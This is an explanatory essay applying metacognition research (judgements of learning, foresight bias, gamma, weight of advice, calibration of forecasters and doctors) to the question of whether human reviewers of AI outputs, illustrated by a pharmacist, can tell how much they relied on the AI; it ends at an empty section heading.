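# Do people who check AI outputs know when they are relying on the AI? Metacognitive monitoring applied to human reviewers

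## What it means to monitor one's own reliance, and how accuracy is measured

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. A pharmacist might read an AI-written reply to a patient who has asked whether two medicines are safe together, find nothing wrong and approve it. If a colleague then asks how much of that approval was the pharmacist's own judgement, the pharmacist can probably answer, perhaps with "nearly all of it". It is less clear what would make that answer true, or how the pharmacist could check it.

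Metacognitive monitoring means tracking one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it in experiments since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to predict what they will remember and then testing them. The same ideas apply to a reviewer, meaning a person who checks an AI output and accepts, corrects or rejects it. The question here is whether reviewers can monitor their reliance, which is the difference the AI's output made to their verdict, compared with what they would have decided without it. Reliance is often harmless and often useful, but it becomes over-reliance when it leads the reviewer to accept a wrong output. Under the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are expected to stay aware of a tendency to over-rely, and much ordinary practice is based on the assumption that reviewers can notice it in themselves.

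### Two levels of thinking

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, proposed the framework that most metacognition researchers went on to adopt. They split thinking into two levels. The object level is the reading, remembering, comparing and deciding that the task requires. The meta level steers the object level using a running model of it. They took the idea of such a model from control theory, where Conant and Ashby had argued that steering a changing process towards a goal requires a model of that process.

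Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, such as a feeling of being unsure or an impression that a paragraph did not make sense. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or ends an activity. Nelson and Narens compared monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control brings in no information about the object level, so good control depends on good monitoring.

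The model at the meta level can be wrong. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own minds as an imperfect instrument whose distortions are worth studying. A report may leave out things that happened and add things that did not. In their early experiments, participants saw pairs of numbers and words once each, then judged which answers they would be most likely to recognise later. People who made the judgements twice gave nearly the same ranking, but the judgements had almost no value as predictions. The researchers first likened this to a fun-house mirror, which distorts a shape the same way every time. They eventually concluded that seeing each pair only once had left too little in long-term memory for participants to monitor. A reviewer's sincere account of their own independence could also be consistent but wrong, so its consistency would not be evidence of its accuracy.

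Faulty monitoring matters because people base their decisions on it even when it is wrong. Koriat, in *Metacognition and Consciousness*, describes experiments in which people answered questions and could withhold any answer they doubted. The correlation between their confidence and their choice to give or withhold an answer averaged above 0.95, and they still relied heavily on confidence when trick questions had made it a poor guide. Likewise, a pharmacist who feels independent of the AI will tend to stop checking, whether or not that feeling is correct.

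The framework comes from memory research, and its standard example is a student preparing for an exam. Nelson and Narens list the stages of that preparation and the judgement that goes with each. The last column of the table below adds the closest equivalent in reviewing AI output.

| Stage of learning | Judgement | What it steers | Nearest counterpart in a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before study | Ease of learning: how hard will this item be? | Choice of method, planned study time | How hard will this output be to check? |
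| During and after study | Judgement of learning: will I still recall this item at the test? | When to stop studying | Have I read this closely enough? |
| When an item will not come to mind | Feeling of knowing: do I know it all the same? | How long to go on searching | Would I find the error if I kept looking? |
| After answering | Confidence: was that answer right? | Whether to let the answer stand | Was my verdict right? |

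None of the four judgements concerns where an answer came from. The closest on Koriat's wider list is source monitoring, in which a person works out the origin of something they remember. Evidence that the judgements in the table are accurate also doesn't show that the pharmacist's estimate of the AI's influence is accurate. Nelson and Narens report that ease-of-learning judgements, judgements of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, and they suspect that each picks up a somewhat different aspect of memory. Someone who can tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones may or may not be able to tell which verdicts they reached alone and which they owe to the AI, so that ability has to be tested separately.

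Reviewers who notice that they are relying on the AI may not act on that knowledge. Koriat and Helstrup (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, point out that how students study depends on their goals and circumstances as well as on how difficult the material feels. Students normally give more time to hard items, but under time pressure they turn to the easy ones. Similarly, a pharmacist with forty replies in the queue may notice that they are relying on the AI and still approve a reply. Nelson and Narens called the extreme case a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no control over it.

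### Three judgements in one review

The pharmacist makes three judgements about the AI-written reply, and they are easy to run together:

- Is the reply right?
- Is my verdict on the reply right?
- How far did the AI shape my verdict?

Deciding whether the AI's reply is right is the task itself, so it belongs to the object level. Asking whether that verdict is right is monitoring, and the result is usually called confidence. When correcting a reply, for example, the pharmacist may be certain that it is wrong but quite unsure of the sentence they have written in its place. Asking how much the AI contributed to the verdict is also monitoring, but of the verdict's cause. The reviewer's answer is their judged reliance.

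A person can get any of these right and the others wrong. Suppose the pharmacist checks a correct reply against a reference book and approves it with well-founded confidence. Without the reply, the pharmacist would have forgotten about the interaction between the two medicines and told the patient something else. If the pharmacist now says that the AI made no difference, only the judged reliance is wrong, and checking the reply cannot reveal that error.

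Most work applying metacognition to AI use has focused on aspects other than monitoring one's own reliance. An early example, *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig et al., 2023), compares the user of a generative system to a manager delegating work to a team. The user has to know what they want, break it into tasks, assess the results and change plan when they fall short. For the assessment step, the paper distinguishes confidence in the AI from confidence in one's own ability to evaluate its output, and counts only the second as metacognitive because it concerns the user's own mind. It cites a chess study in which players' confidence in themselves predicted how much they relied on an AI adviser, while their confidence in the adviser did not.

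Tankelevitch and colleagues also suggested how users' self-confidence could become inaccurate. People infer such judgements from cues such as how quickly an answer arrived or how easily it reads. A long, fluent text that appears within seconds might therefore raise a user's confidence in the text and, with it, their confidence in their own ability to assess it. They offered this as a hypothesis for others to test. They also discuss self-awareness, which they define broadly enough to include awareness of what influences one's behaviour, but they apply it mainly to knowing one's goals and deciding whether a task suits the AI. They say little about knowing how much the AI contributed to a verdict one has already given.

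In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) put the AI itself at the object level. They propose a model of three student skills, called CoRe-3. *Framing* means specifying the task before the AI produces anything. *Judging* means finding the flaws in what it produces, which the model equates with monitoring. *Steering* means sending back corrections, which it equates with control. They call this monitoring "exo-directed" because the student is watching a process outside their own head. They add, reasonably, that this is harder in one respect than watching oneself, since the AI's competence differs from the student's and is hidden from them. So far they have tested the model only on simulated learners, with one language model producing the learners' work and others grading it. The scores for the three skills did separate as intended. Something of the kind seems needed, since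 they cite an analysis of 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT in which students explicitly verified the AI's output in about 4 per cent and corrected it in about 2.5 per cent.

CoRe-3 is a sensible model of checking, but it shifts attention away from the reviewer's own thinking. Its *Judging* skill includes deciding how far to rely on an output. A student could make this forward-looking decision well every time without being able to say afterwards which conclusions they would have reached alone. Asking about judged reliance returns the reviewer's own thinking to the object level, with the AI's output as one influence on it.

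### Agreement is not reliance

Checking whether a pharmacist judges their own reliance accurately requires a measure of their actual reliance. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), eight report some measure of how often the reviewer agrees with the AI. Agreement alone is not enough to measure reliance, because a pharmacist who agrees with the AI on 95 replies out of 100 may be approving them without checking, or may be a good pharmacist working with a good AI. Asking about trust does not measure reliance either, because trust is an attitude and a person may have to rely on a system they distrust.

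Researchers also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. They differ on cases where the pharmacist would have been wrong alone, the AI is wrong in the same way, and the final verdict is wrong. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, this is over-reliance, because the reviewer accepted bad advice. Under a newer view, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, it is not, because the AI did not change the verdict. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional definition and ten used the newer one, so two published rates of over-reliance may not measure the same thing. The newer definition fits the meaning of reliance better, because the AI did not cause a mistake that the pharmacist would have made without it.

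What the reviewer would have decided without the AI is a counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. Researchers approximate it in two ways.

One is to take a first answer before showing the AI's. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge–advisor system: a person gives an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. With yes-or-no verdicts, the researcher counts how often people switch to the adviser's side. With numbers, the researcher can compute the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

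weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pharmacist first proposes a dose of 100 mg, the AI then recommends 200 mg, and the pharmacist settles on 160 mg. The weight of advice is (160 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.6. A value of 0 means that the person kept their first answer, and a value of 1 means that they adopted the advice in full. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts the fraction, which would give 1.67 here.) *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested high quality, so a weight of 0.6 would be on the high side.

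This measure has several limitations. It doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was right. The pharmacist relied too little on the advice if 200 mg is the correct dose, and too much if that dose is dangerous. When the first estimate already equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined, which reflects the point that agreement alone shows nothing about reliance. The formula also attributes the whole change to the advice, although a second look might have shifted the estimate without it. Writing down a first answer may also alter what people do next, perhaps by committing them to it. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, by Himmelstein and Budescu, studies this effect.

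The other approach uses a control group. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns pharmacists to work with or without AI, and 60 of the 100 without it call the combination of medicines safe, compared with 85 of the 100 who have read the AI's reply. The reply raised the rate by 25 percentage points, and nobody had to record a verdict before reading it. However, this result describes only the group. It doesn't identify which of the 85 would have answered differently without the reply, and if the reply also dissuaded a few pharmacists from calling the combination safe, it changed more than 25 verdicts. A researcher can still use the figure to check the group's own estimate of the AI's influence. If only ten of the 100 say that the AI changed their verdict, the group is underestimating that influence. Whether any one pharmacist can identify the verdicts that the AI changed remains unknown.

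Both methods are easiest to use when verdicts are numbers or simple choices. Raees and Papangelis note that research has hardly begun on generated text, which often has no single correct version. A reviewer's decision to approve or reject such a text is still a simple choice, but the reviewer's edits are much harder to score.

### Scoring the reviewer's own estimate

Once researchers have measured reliance, they can compare it with reviewers' own judgements of how much they relied on the AI. Metacognition research separates two aspects of this comparison, resolution and calibration. Resolution is how well a person's judgements distinguish between items, in this case between verdicts the AI influenced and those it did not. Calibration is how closely the overall level of the judgements matches the true level, and a consistent gap between the two is called bias.

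Suppose a pharmacist handles eight patients' questions. For each one, the pharmacist writes down an answer, reads the AI's reply, gives a final verdict, and then says whether that verdict was reliant on the AI or independent. The AI's reply changed the verdict in five of the eight cases.

| | AI moved the verdict | AI did not move it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist judges "reliant" | 3 | 1 | 4 |
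| Pharmacist judges "independent" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 8 |

The standard index of resolution is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which works by comparing pairs. Set each of the five moved verdicts beside each of the three unmoved ones, which makes fifteen pairs. A pair is concordant if the pharmacist called the moved verdict reliant and the unmoved one independent. There are 3 × 2 = 6 of these. A pair is discordant if the pharmacist had them the wrong way round, and there are 1 × 2 = 2. In the other seven pairs the pharmacist gave both verdicts the same label, and gamma leaves such ties out. It is the difference between the concordant and discordant pairs, divided by their sum:

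gamma = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5

Gamma ranges from −1, where every untied pair is ordered wrongly, to +1, where every untied pair is ordered correctly. A gamma of 0 is no better than chance. A gamma of 0.5 means that when the pharmacist distinguished between a moved and an unmoved verdict, the distinction was correct three times out of four, which is moderate discrimination.

The pharmacist judged that four in eight verdicts relied on the AI, but the AI had influenced five in eight. Bias is therefore 4/8 − 5/8 = −0.125, which means the pharmacist slightly underestimates the AI's influence overall.

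A reviewer can do perfectly on one score and badly on the other. Imagine a second pharmacist whom the AI also moved five times in eight, and who also says "reliant" five times, but about only two of the moved verdicts and all three of the unmoved ones. The totals match, so the bias is zero, but there are no concordant pairs and nine discordant ones, so gamma is −1. This pharmacist knows how often the AI sways them but misjudges which verdicts it swayed. Another reviewer might put the AI's share at 20 per cent for every verdict that it strongly influenced and at 10 per cent for all the rest, which orders the verdicts perfectly but greatly understates the AI's share in most of them.

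Koriat explains that a student needs calibration to decide when to stop studying, and resolution to decide which parts of the material to spend time on. Much the same is true of reviewers. A pharmacist with good calibration knows whether their approvals, taken together, need a second look. They need good resolution to know which approvals to recheck, so resolution is more useful for catching particular errors.

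Measuring calibration, unlike measuring resolution, requires the judgement and the fact to be on the same scale. If the pharmacist in the dosing example puts the AI's share at 40 per cent and the weight of advice is 0.6, the pharmacist has underestimated the share by 20 percentage points. If the pharmacist instead circles 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, a researcher cannot calculate a difference. The researcher could still compute gamma over many such ratings, but would need further assumptions about what a 3 means to claim that the pharmacist under- or overestimates the AI's share.

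Measuring resolution also requires several judgements from the same person. Many studies ask each participant once and then correlate the answers across participants, which measures something different. In Koriat's account of eyewitness research, a witness's confidence is a fairly good guide to which of their own answers are right, but the more confident of two witnesses is often no more accurate than the other.

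Nelson and Narens chose gamma because it requires no assumption about how the judgements are distributed, is unaffected by ties, and has the same expected value whether a person says "sure" readily or reluctantly. The last property is useful here because some reviewers will admit to reliance more readily than others. However, *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* lists gamma among the indexes that fail to control for how well people do the underlying task, so a difference in skill can look like a difference in self-knowledge. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, put 17 measures through the same tests and found all of them valid but none perfect. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent results when the same people returned for a second session.

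Those results concern confidence in right and wrong answers, and judged reliance may be no easier to measure. Small samples add to the difficulty. If the pharmacist in the table had called one of the three verdicts correctly identified as reliant "independent", gamma would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.14. A score from eight reviews can illustrate the method, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to trust a particular reviewer.

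### When the AI's answer comes first

All of the pharmacist's scores so far depend on an answer the pharmacist wrote down before seeing the AI's. In ordinary reviewing, the AI-written reply is usually on the screen when the pharmacist opens the case, so the record shows only the AI's 200 mg and the pharmacist's 160 mg. The weight of advice can't be calculated from those two doses, because it also depends on what the pharmacist would have chosen alone. It would be 0.6 if that choice was 100 mg, 0.2 if it was 150 mg, and zero if it was 160 mg.

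Few experiments have studied this situation. Of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 asked participants for an answer before showing them the AI's. Only four, some of which ran both versions, showed the AI's advice from the start, and that version cannot measure whether participants switched to the AI's answer. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the best measurements of reliance come from people unlike most professional reviewers, working in an order that most professional reviewers do not follow. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, has the same problem, because students who use ChatGPT to learn something often have no answer of their own yet, which leaves no initial decision to record.

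A researcher can get around this with a control group, but the pharmacist cannot. When asked how much of the approval was their own, the pharmacist has no earlier answer to remember and must imagine one while the AI's reply is in plain view. Koriat describes how people who study a question and its answer side by side become too sure that they could produce the answer from the question alone, because they fail to discount what they can currently see. Koriat and Bjork called this foresight bias. It resembles the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when judging what a less informed person would think. The evidence comes from students memorising pairs of words, so for reviewers it supports only a prediction that the pharmacist will tend to overrate what they would have worked out alone, and that an answer of "nearly all of it" will tend to be too high.

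## Students judging what they have learned

In a typical experiment on metacognitive monitoring, a student studies pairs of unrelated words, such as "ocean–tree", and says for each pair how likely they are to recall the second word later when they see the first. This prediction is called a judgement of learning. The researcher then tests the student on every pair and compares each prediction with the result.

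### Judging at once and judging later

Students predict their later recall much more accurately if they wait a little before judging. Nelson and Dunlosky reported this in 1991, and Dunlosky and Nelson tested it with different ways of studying in *Does the Sensitivity of Judgments of Learning … Depend on When the JOLs Occur?* (1994). In their first experiment, 36 students studied 60 word pairs for ten seconds each. For half of the pairs they formed a mental image linking the two words, and they repeated the other half aloud. A computer then showed them the first word alone and asked how confident they were of recalling the second in about ten minutes. The question came immediately after study for half of the pairs, and at least 30 seconds later for the rest, once the student had worked on other pairs.

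Students' immediate predictions barely separated the pairs they later recalled from those they forgot. Gamma, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect ordering, averaged 0.18 for immediate predictions and 0.83 for delayed ones. This means that when a student rated two pairs differently and later recalled only one of them, the recalled pair had the higher rating about 59% of the time for immediate predictions and more than 90% of the time for delayed ones. In a second experiment, with 56 students and a different set of study methods, gamma was between 0.12 and 0.20 for immediate predictions and between 0.71 and 0.91 for delayed ones.

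The difference is clearest for pairs that students had repeated aloud. When students rated their chance of recalling a pair immediately after studying it, they later recalled only 38 per cent of the pairs they had rated at 80 per cent. When they made the ratings after a delay, they recalled 96 per cent of the pairs they had been certain they would recall and 3 per cent of those they had given no chance.

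Waiting also made students' judgements more sensitive to how they had studied. In the second experiment, students saw some pairs twice in a row and others twice with different pairs in between, and they remembered the spaced pairs better. Their judgements were higher for spaced pairs only when made after a delay. Students could judge this way by noticing which words came to mind, without knowing that spacing was the cause. Similarly, a reviewer might notice that an answer feels familiar without knowing that the AI is the reason.

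Dunlosky and Nelson had found earlier that delaying the judgment makes it more accurate when the student sees only the first word of the pair, but not when both words are on the screen.

### Why waiting helps

Dunlosky and Nelson explain the effect by the difference between short-term and long-term memory. Just after study, the answer is still in short-term memory, so it comes to mind easily whether or not the student has learned it. This masks the information from long-term memory, which the later test depends on. After half a minute of other work, the answer is no longer in short-term memory, and a student who can still retrieve it will probably be able to do so ten minutes later.

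Spellman and Bjork proposed in 1992 that delayed judgements are partly self-fulfilling. Shown "ocean–" after a delay, a student judges their memory of the word pair by trying to recall "tree". Recalling it is practice that strengthens the memory, while failing leaves the memory weak, so the later test tends to confirm the judgement. *The Integrated Nature of Metamemory and Memory* (Dunlosky and Bjork, 2008) describes evidence for both explanations. When Narens and colleagues separated the two contributions mathematically, the self-fulfilling account explained their data better. But another team found the same delay effect with people's vivid memories of dramatic events, which that account cannot easily explain.

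*Judgments of Learning at Delays* examines whether the effect might also come partly from how students use the rating scale. After a delay, students choose the ends of the scale much more often than the middle. But their recall of the pairs they had repeated aloud suggests they had good reason to, since their extreme ratings were nearly always right.

Nelson, Narens and Dunlosky (2004), in *A Revised Methodology for Research on Metamemory*, added a step in which students try to recall the answer just before judging how well they have learned it. This lets researchers see directly what the student could retrieve at that moment. Koriat and Helstrup report that delayed judgements depended heavily on whether the answer came to mind.

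Which explanation is right matters for reviewers. If delay works by clearing the answer from short-term memory, a pharmacist might benefit from looking away from the AI's reply before judging how much it influenced their verdict. If delay works by strengthening the memory that the test will measure, less of the benefit should carry over, because recalling the reply cannot change how much it influenced a verdict already given.

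### Inferring memory from cues

Koriat proposed in 1997 that people cannot measure a memory's strength and have to infer it from cues, such as how easily a word came to mind, how hard the material looked or what they believe about their own memory. Their judgement of what they have learned is then only as accurate as the cues. Koriat and Helstrup favour this account over what they call the direct-access theory, in which people judge their learning by inspecting the memory itself.

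The best evidence for this view comes from cases where a cue is misleading. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) had people answer questions and then predict whether they would be able to recall each answer later without seeing the question again. The faster an answer had come, the more confident people were of recalling it, but they were more likely to recall the answers that had come slowly. This should not have happened if they had been judging the strength of their memories directly.

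Psychologists call this kind of ease fluency. It affects confidence in answers as well as predictions about memory. Koriat and Helstrup describe an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay in which seeing possible answers beforehand made those answers come to mind faster and made people more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In another experiment, people tried to recall strings of letters and judged whether they would recognise the full string. The more letters they produced, the surer they were that they would recognise it, whether or not the letters were correct.

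People can also respond to a cue without noticing it. Dunlosky and Nelson describe a study in which researchers flashed either the correct answer or a nonsense word a quarter of a second before each judgement, without students being aware of it. Students gave higher predictions after the correct answer. They seem to have mistaken the effect of the flashed word for evidence of their own memory.

Fluency is still often a good guide, because correct answers usually come to mind faster than wrong ones. But it is only one cue among several. In Dunlosky and Nelson's second experiment, seeing a pair twice in a row should have made it easier to process, yet students did not rate those pairs higher than spaced ones.

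Knowing that a cue is misleading does little to stop people from using it. Students expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes little or no difference to memory. Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf (2026), in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, tried to correct this and similar errors in four experiments. Participants studied and recalled three lists of words, and some got feedback after each. In the first experiment, one group saw every word again, sorted by print size, with their own prediction and whether they had recalled it. Two later experiments added an explanation that large words can seem easier to learn when they are not. The effect of print size on predictions shrank with practice in three of the experiments, but it shrank just as much for people who got no feedback. The explanation partly corrected a different error in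 one experiment, but not in the next.

People seem to find it hard to apply general knowledge to particular items. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004), in *Predicting One's Own Forgetting*, told students to expect a test immediately, after a day or after a week. The students' predictions were the same in all three cases. Those expecting a test after a week predicted that they would recall over half of the words but recalled fewer than a fifth. When the researchers instead asked people to estimate recall after several intervals, the estimates closely matched the real rates of forgetting. People knew that memories fade, but they did not use that knowledge when judging a single word pair. A reviewer may similarly know that people over-rely on AI and still not suspect that they are doing so with the reply they are reading.

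### Judging with the answer in view

Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, traced foresight bias to the difference between how likely one word is to bring another to mind and how closely related the two words seem when seen together. Foresight bias is people's overconfidence, while they can see an answer, that they will be able to produce it later. When given "kittens", 72 per cent of people think of "cats", but only 2 per cent think of "kittens" when given "cats". The two words look equally related in either order when shown side by side.

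In one of their experiments, 20 students studied 24 related pairs of words along with unrelated ones. Half of the related pairs ran in the strong direction, from "kittens" to "cats", and half in the weak direction, as from "cats" to "kittens". For the strong pairs, students predicted that they would recall 78.1 per cent and recalled 78.8 per cent. For the weak pairs, they predicted 75.7 per cent but recalled only 60.3 per cent. They hardly lowered their predictions for the weak pairs because, with both words in view, they did not notice the other words that "cats" might bring to mind.

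Predictions were accurate for the strong pairs, which limits how far this finding extends. The bias appears when the answer reveals a connection the question alone would not have suggested. Koriat and Bjork stress that seeing the answer does not by itself make people overconfident.

Kelley and Jacoby asked people to predict how difficult others would find each of a set of anagrams. People who had first solved the anagram themselves predicted quite well. Those who saw the solution while judging did much worse, presumably because they had not experienced the difficulty themselves. A pharmacist who reads the AI's answer before trying the question is in a similar position.

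People can learn to correct for foresight bias to some extent. Koriat and Bjork, in *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied*, found that the bias weakened when students had already taken a test, and when they judged their learning after a delay.

### Understanding a text

Reviewing a paragraph is more like reading than memorising word pairs, and people are poor at judging how well they have understood what they read. Researchers usually measure this by having someone read several texts, rate their understanding of each and take a test on all of them. *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) combined 35 years of this research and found an average correlation of only 0.24 between ratings and test scores. If that figure is taken as a gamma, a reader who rates one text above another has them in the right order about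 62 times in 100. A later meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), also describes learners as strikingly poor at judging their comprehension.

Dunlosky and Bjork cite Maki's conclusion that people predicting their score on a text may rely on how difficult the text looks, which anyone else could judge equally well. Readers' judgements may therefore draw little on their own experience of reading. People who have already answered a question, however, seem to know something about their performance that an outsider does not.

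Thiede, Anderson and Therriault (2003) showed in *Accuracy of Metacognitive Monitoring Affects Learning of Texts* that better monitoring can lead to better learning. They gave 66 students six encyclopedia-style texts of more than 1,000 words each. One group read all six and then wrote five keywords for each from memory. A second group wrote the keywords right after reading each text, and a third wrote none. All the students then rated their understanding, took a test, chose which texts to reread and took a longer test.

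The three groups scored about the same on the first test, but the group that wrote keywords after a delay was much better at judging which texts it had understood. This affected what the students chose to reread. The first column of the table gives the gamma correlation between students' ratings and their choices. A value near −1 means they consistently chose the texts they thought they had understood least.

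| Group | Ratings and choice to reread (gamma) | First-test score, texts chosen | First-test score, texts not chosen | Second-test score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords after a delay | −0.79 | 27% | 78% | 66% |
| Keywords at once | −0.35 | 43% | 49% | 51% |
| No keywords | −0.36 | 44% | 55% | 55% |

The students who wrote delayed keywords reread the texts they had failed to understand. The other two groups reread about as many texts but chose them little better than at random, and they learned less.

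Waiting alone cannot explain the advantage, because all three groups read every text before rating any of them, and saw only a text's title when they rated it. Only the first group had tried to recall each text after a delay and seen how much they could produce. Readers do not seem to do this unprompted. Ariel, Karpicke and colleagues (2021) found that asking students to judge their understanding usually did not help them learn, but telling them to retrieve the material before judging led to large gains.

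Poor monitoring also affects when people stop studying. Thiede and colleagues use a model in which a student sets a goal, keeps estimating their progress and stops when they think they have reached the goal. Suppose a student decides to study "cats–kittens" pairs until they expect to recall about three quarters of them. Going by Koriat and Bjork's figures, that student would stop when they could recall only about 60 per cent, and would not notice the shortfall until the test.

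### Five predictions for reviewers

None of these experiments involved people reviewing AI outputs. The predictions below are inferences from how students behave, and any of them could be wrong.

1. A reviewer who can see the AI's answer will overestimate their chance of having reached it alone, and so understate their reliance. The error should be largest for answers that look obvious only once someone has stated them, such as an uncommon interaction between two medicines. It should be small when the pharmacist would have thought of the answer anyway.

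2. Fluent text will raise a reviewer's confidence, as Tankelevitch and colleagues suggested, whether or not it is right. Ease is a helpful cue when right answers come more easily than wrong ones. If an AI system writes its wrong replies as smoothly as its right ones, ease of reading will make the pharmacist more confident in both and will not help to tell them apart. The evidence for this prediction is less direct than for the first, because the experiments varied how quickly answers came to mind or how large the print was, and reviewers are responding to the quality of prose.

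3. Reviewers will judge themselves more accurately after a delay, with the output hidden, or after producing an answer of their own. Producing an answer looks the most promising of these. Waiting has a drawback for judged reliance, because the pharmacist may forget how they reached the verdict. They should also write their own answer down, since people who learn the correct answer tend to misremember what they said before, an error known as hindsight bias. The improvement may be modest. Across 35 studies of problem-solving, Janssen and Lazonder (2024) found that training and other aids improved students' monitoring only slightly, with an average effect of 0.25 standard deviations.

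4. Judged reliance will follow the cues available when the reviewer makes the judgement, and these may have little to do with the AI's actual effect. Likely cues include how long the review took, how much the pharmacist edited and whether they remember disagreeing with anything. A pharmacist who spends five minutes improving the wording of a reply may feel independent even if they accepted its main recommendation within seconds. Another who approves a reply unchanged may feel reliant, although they already knew the answer.

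5. Reviewers who monitor themselves poorly will stop checking too early, because anything that makes them feel surer will shorten the check. They will also spend effort in the wrong places, like the students who reread texts they had already understood.

### Where the comparison is weak

Students judging what they have learned predict a future event, whereas a reviewer estimating their reliance on an AI is explaining a past one. Source monitoring, which means judging where a memory or idea came from, is closer to the reviewer's task, but people make mistakes in that too. Dunlosky and Bjork discuss cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, in which someone sincerely presents another person's idea as their own. A pharmacist could do the same with an AI's suggestion. Even a pharmacist who remembered that the suggestion came from the AI would not know from that whether they would have thought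 of it anyway.

Most of the experiments also asked students to recall an answer, while reviewers usually decide whether an answer in front of them is correct. That task is more like a recognition test, in which a person picks out something they have seen before. Thiede and Dunlosky, in *Delaying Students' Metacognitive Monitoring Improves Their Accuracy in Predicting Their Recognition Performance*, found that students' judgements predicted recognition less accurately than recall, although delay improved both. Reviewers therefore probably couldn't match the very high accuracy of students' delayed judgements about word pairs. The word pairs also contained no errors, so students never had to decide whether to trust what they were learning.

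According to *Do immediate judgments of learning alter memory performance?*, asking students to predict their memory straight after studying sometimes changes how well they remember. Similarly, asking a pharmacist after every reply how much they relied on the AI might make them review the next one more carefully, or just more slowly. Their later answers would then describe this changed way of working rather than their usual one.

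The most important difference is that students eventually take a test. A student who was sure of a word and cannot recall it finds out that the feeling was wrong, and Koriat and Bjork's later experiments suggest that this experience can reduce foresight bias. Pharmacists rarely get this correction. If a patient comes to harm, the pharmacist may learn that the approved reply was wrong, but they won't know what they would have told the patient without it. A pharmacist could therefore keep misjudging their reliance on the AI for years without finding out.

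## Doctors, forecasters and estate agents judging their own decisions

Studies of professionals, most of which predate AI advice, show that some are remarkably good at knowing whether a judgement is right. The professionals whom psychologists have tested are much worse at knowing what led to the judgement. This second finding may be surprising, because a pharmacist, unlike a student memorising word pairs for an experiment, has years of training and makes the same kind of decision every day.

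### Knowing whether one is right

Weather forecasters are the best-known example of good calibration. American forecasters have attached probabilities to their rain forecasts since 1965, so their calibration is easy to check. If it is good, it should rain on 70 per cent of the days for which they said 70 per cent. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes a year of forecasts that the United States Weather Bureau collected across the country in 1967 and 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. For forecasts two periods further ahead, the average difference was 5 points.

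Weather forecasters can also judge how sure to be of their temperature forecasts. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting in the Real World*, asked two experienced forecasters in Denver for a range with a 50 per cent chance of containing the day's high or low, and a wider range with a 75 per cent chance. Over 132 forecasts, the temperature fell inside the narrower range 45 per cent of the time and inside the wider one 73 per cent of the time. Most people give ranges that are far too narrow. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, people gave ranges they were 98 per cent sure of, but the true value fell outside them 20 to 50 per cent of the time.

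But forecasters can be well calibrated without knowing much. Murphy showed this by splitting the Brier score, a standard score for probability forecasts, into three parts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, so lower is better.

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on c, the share of days when it rains, and equals c × (1 − c). Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency of rain on the days when the forecaster gave that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and c.

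Suppose it rains on five days out of ten. One forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on five of the days, four of which are wet, and a 20 per cent chance on the other five, one of which is wet. The uncertainty is 0.25, the calibration error is 0 and the resolution is 0.09, so the score is 0.16. A second forecaster says 50 per cent every day. The calibration error and the resolution are then both 0, so the score is 0.25. Similarly, a pharmacist who feels 95 per cent sure of every reply could be perfectly calibrated without knowing which ones to recheck.

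Doctors' confidence seems to follow their accuracy much less closely than forecasters' does. In one online experiment, 118 general internists in the United States tried to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. They received the history, examination and test results in stages, and after each stage listed possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They diagnosed 55.3 per cent of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8 per cent of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors also asked for fewer further tests, so a doctor who was wrongly confident was less likely to discover the mistake.

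The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the researchers picked some cases for their difficulty, whereas forecasters predict whatever weather occurs. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that nobody can be well calibrated on a handful of deceptive questions. Asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia will make many people look overconfident, even if they generally know their own limits. But difficult cases cannot fully explain why the doctors' confidence fell by less than one point out of ten while their accuracy fell by almost 50 percentage points. Doctors who recognised which cases were hard would have lowered their confidence much further.

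### Practice with prompt feedback

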